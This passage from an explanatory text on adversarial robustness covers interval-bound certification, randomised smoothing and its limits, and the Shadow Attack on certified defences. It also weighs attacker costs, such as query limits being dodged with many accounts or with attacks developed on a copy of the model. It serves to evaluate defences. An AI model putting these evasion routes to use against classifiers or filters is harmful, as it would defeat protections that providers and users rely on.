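For a linear classifier, the formula for the worst-case margin determines exactly whether each input is safe, so all three figures can be equal. Neural networks have no such formula. One common method instead calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each internal signal could take if the input varied within its limits. The input is safe if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

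These ranges are usually wider than they need to be, so a method can fail to certify an input even when no attack exists. Suppose an input x can vary between −1 and 1, two internal signals both equal x, and the correct class leads by 1 plus the first signal minus the second. The signals always cancel, so the lead is always 1 and no attack can work. But a method that tracks each signal separately has to allow for the first being −1 while the second is 1, which would make the lead −1, so it can't certify the input.

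The gap between the bounds can be small. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network whose inventors had trained it with certification in mind and had proved that its accuracy was at least 93.32% under changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. True robust accuracy on the test set must lie between these figures, so no future attack within the limit can lower it by more than 0.64 percentage points below AutoAttack's result. MNIST is a very easy task, though. For CIFAR-10 with large perturbations, Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training.

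Randomised smoothing works on larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. The program adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all, and outputs the most common class. If that class has probability p when the noise has standard deviation σ, the output stays the same for every change shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. A flat boundary is the worst case for a given p, and the formula gives the exact distance to it.

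With σ = 0.25, colour values from 0 to 1, and p = 0.9, the certified length is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The usual CIFAR-10 threat model lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by up to 8/255 each, for a total length of up to 1.74. Against an attacker who can change every value, a certified length of 0.32 guarantees safety only for changes of less than about 1.5/255 per value. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all agreed, this would show with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a certified length of 0.95. More noise would extend the guarantee but make the images harder to recognise.

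*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly reports that smoothing currently takes a lot of computation and typically certifies robustness only to changes smaller than those a person would fail to notice. It finds no defence that combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to scale.

A certificate also covers only the changes in its threat model. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which targets certified defences. No attack can succeed within a correctly certified range, so such an attack has to use changes outside it, which may still look harmless to a person. The altered image can even receive a certificate, because a certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is right. For language models, where the permitted changes are hard to define, a proof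 can cover only a narrow set of them, such as replacing a few words with others from a fixed list.

### How much an attacker can spend

Adaptive tests usually assume an attacker with plenty of time, computing power and expertise. Real attackers have limited budgets. Providers can limit how many queries an account may send and ban suspicious accounts, and many attackers will move on to an easier target. On this view, a defence that fails against a team of specialists may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that filters that failed their tests can still block some unsophisticated attacks.

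They nevertheless gave their attackers large computing resources, because they wanted to know whether the defences worked, not how much effort it took to break them. Ciphers also depend on limits to computing power, but breaking a good one would take more than any existing technology can deliver. A defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in 24 hours is far weaker. Athalye and colleagues likewise think it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps. They consider two defences equally robust even if an attack takes one second against one and ten seconds against the other.

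Whether a cost deters an attacker depends on how often he can reuse the attack. Suppose finding an attack takes three days on eight rented processors, which costs $1,728 at $3 an hour each. A thief would not pay that to make one fraudulent purchase of $200. If the same attack works for 1,000 purchases, it costs him less than $2 per purchase. Once someone publishes the attack, later attackers pay almost nothing.

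Query limits are a stronger argument than computing limits because the provider controls them. An account limited to 1,000 queries a day would need between nine days and almost nine months for the median attacks in Lowd and Meek's experiments on spam filters. A spammer with 100 accounts could finish the quickest of these attacks in a few hours and the slowest in under three days. Query limits also do little against an attacker who develops the attack on a copy of the model and sends only the finished input.

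These costs belong in the attacker's payoff. If an attack costs c and succeeds with probability p, and success is worth v to the attacker, he attacks only when pv > c, so a defender can gain by raising c even if p stays the same. But c depends on the whole system, including its account checks and monitoring, so testers have to attack those parts as well. A test that stops PGD after ten steps doesn't measure c, because a real attacker can run the eleventh step for a fraction of a cent. A provider could instead state that breaking its filter takes at least 10,000 queries and that it bans accounts after 100 suspicious queries, then pay outsiders to try to break the filter with fewer queries or without getting banned.
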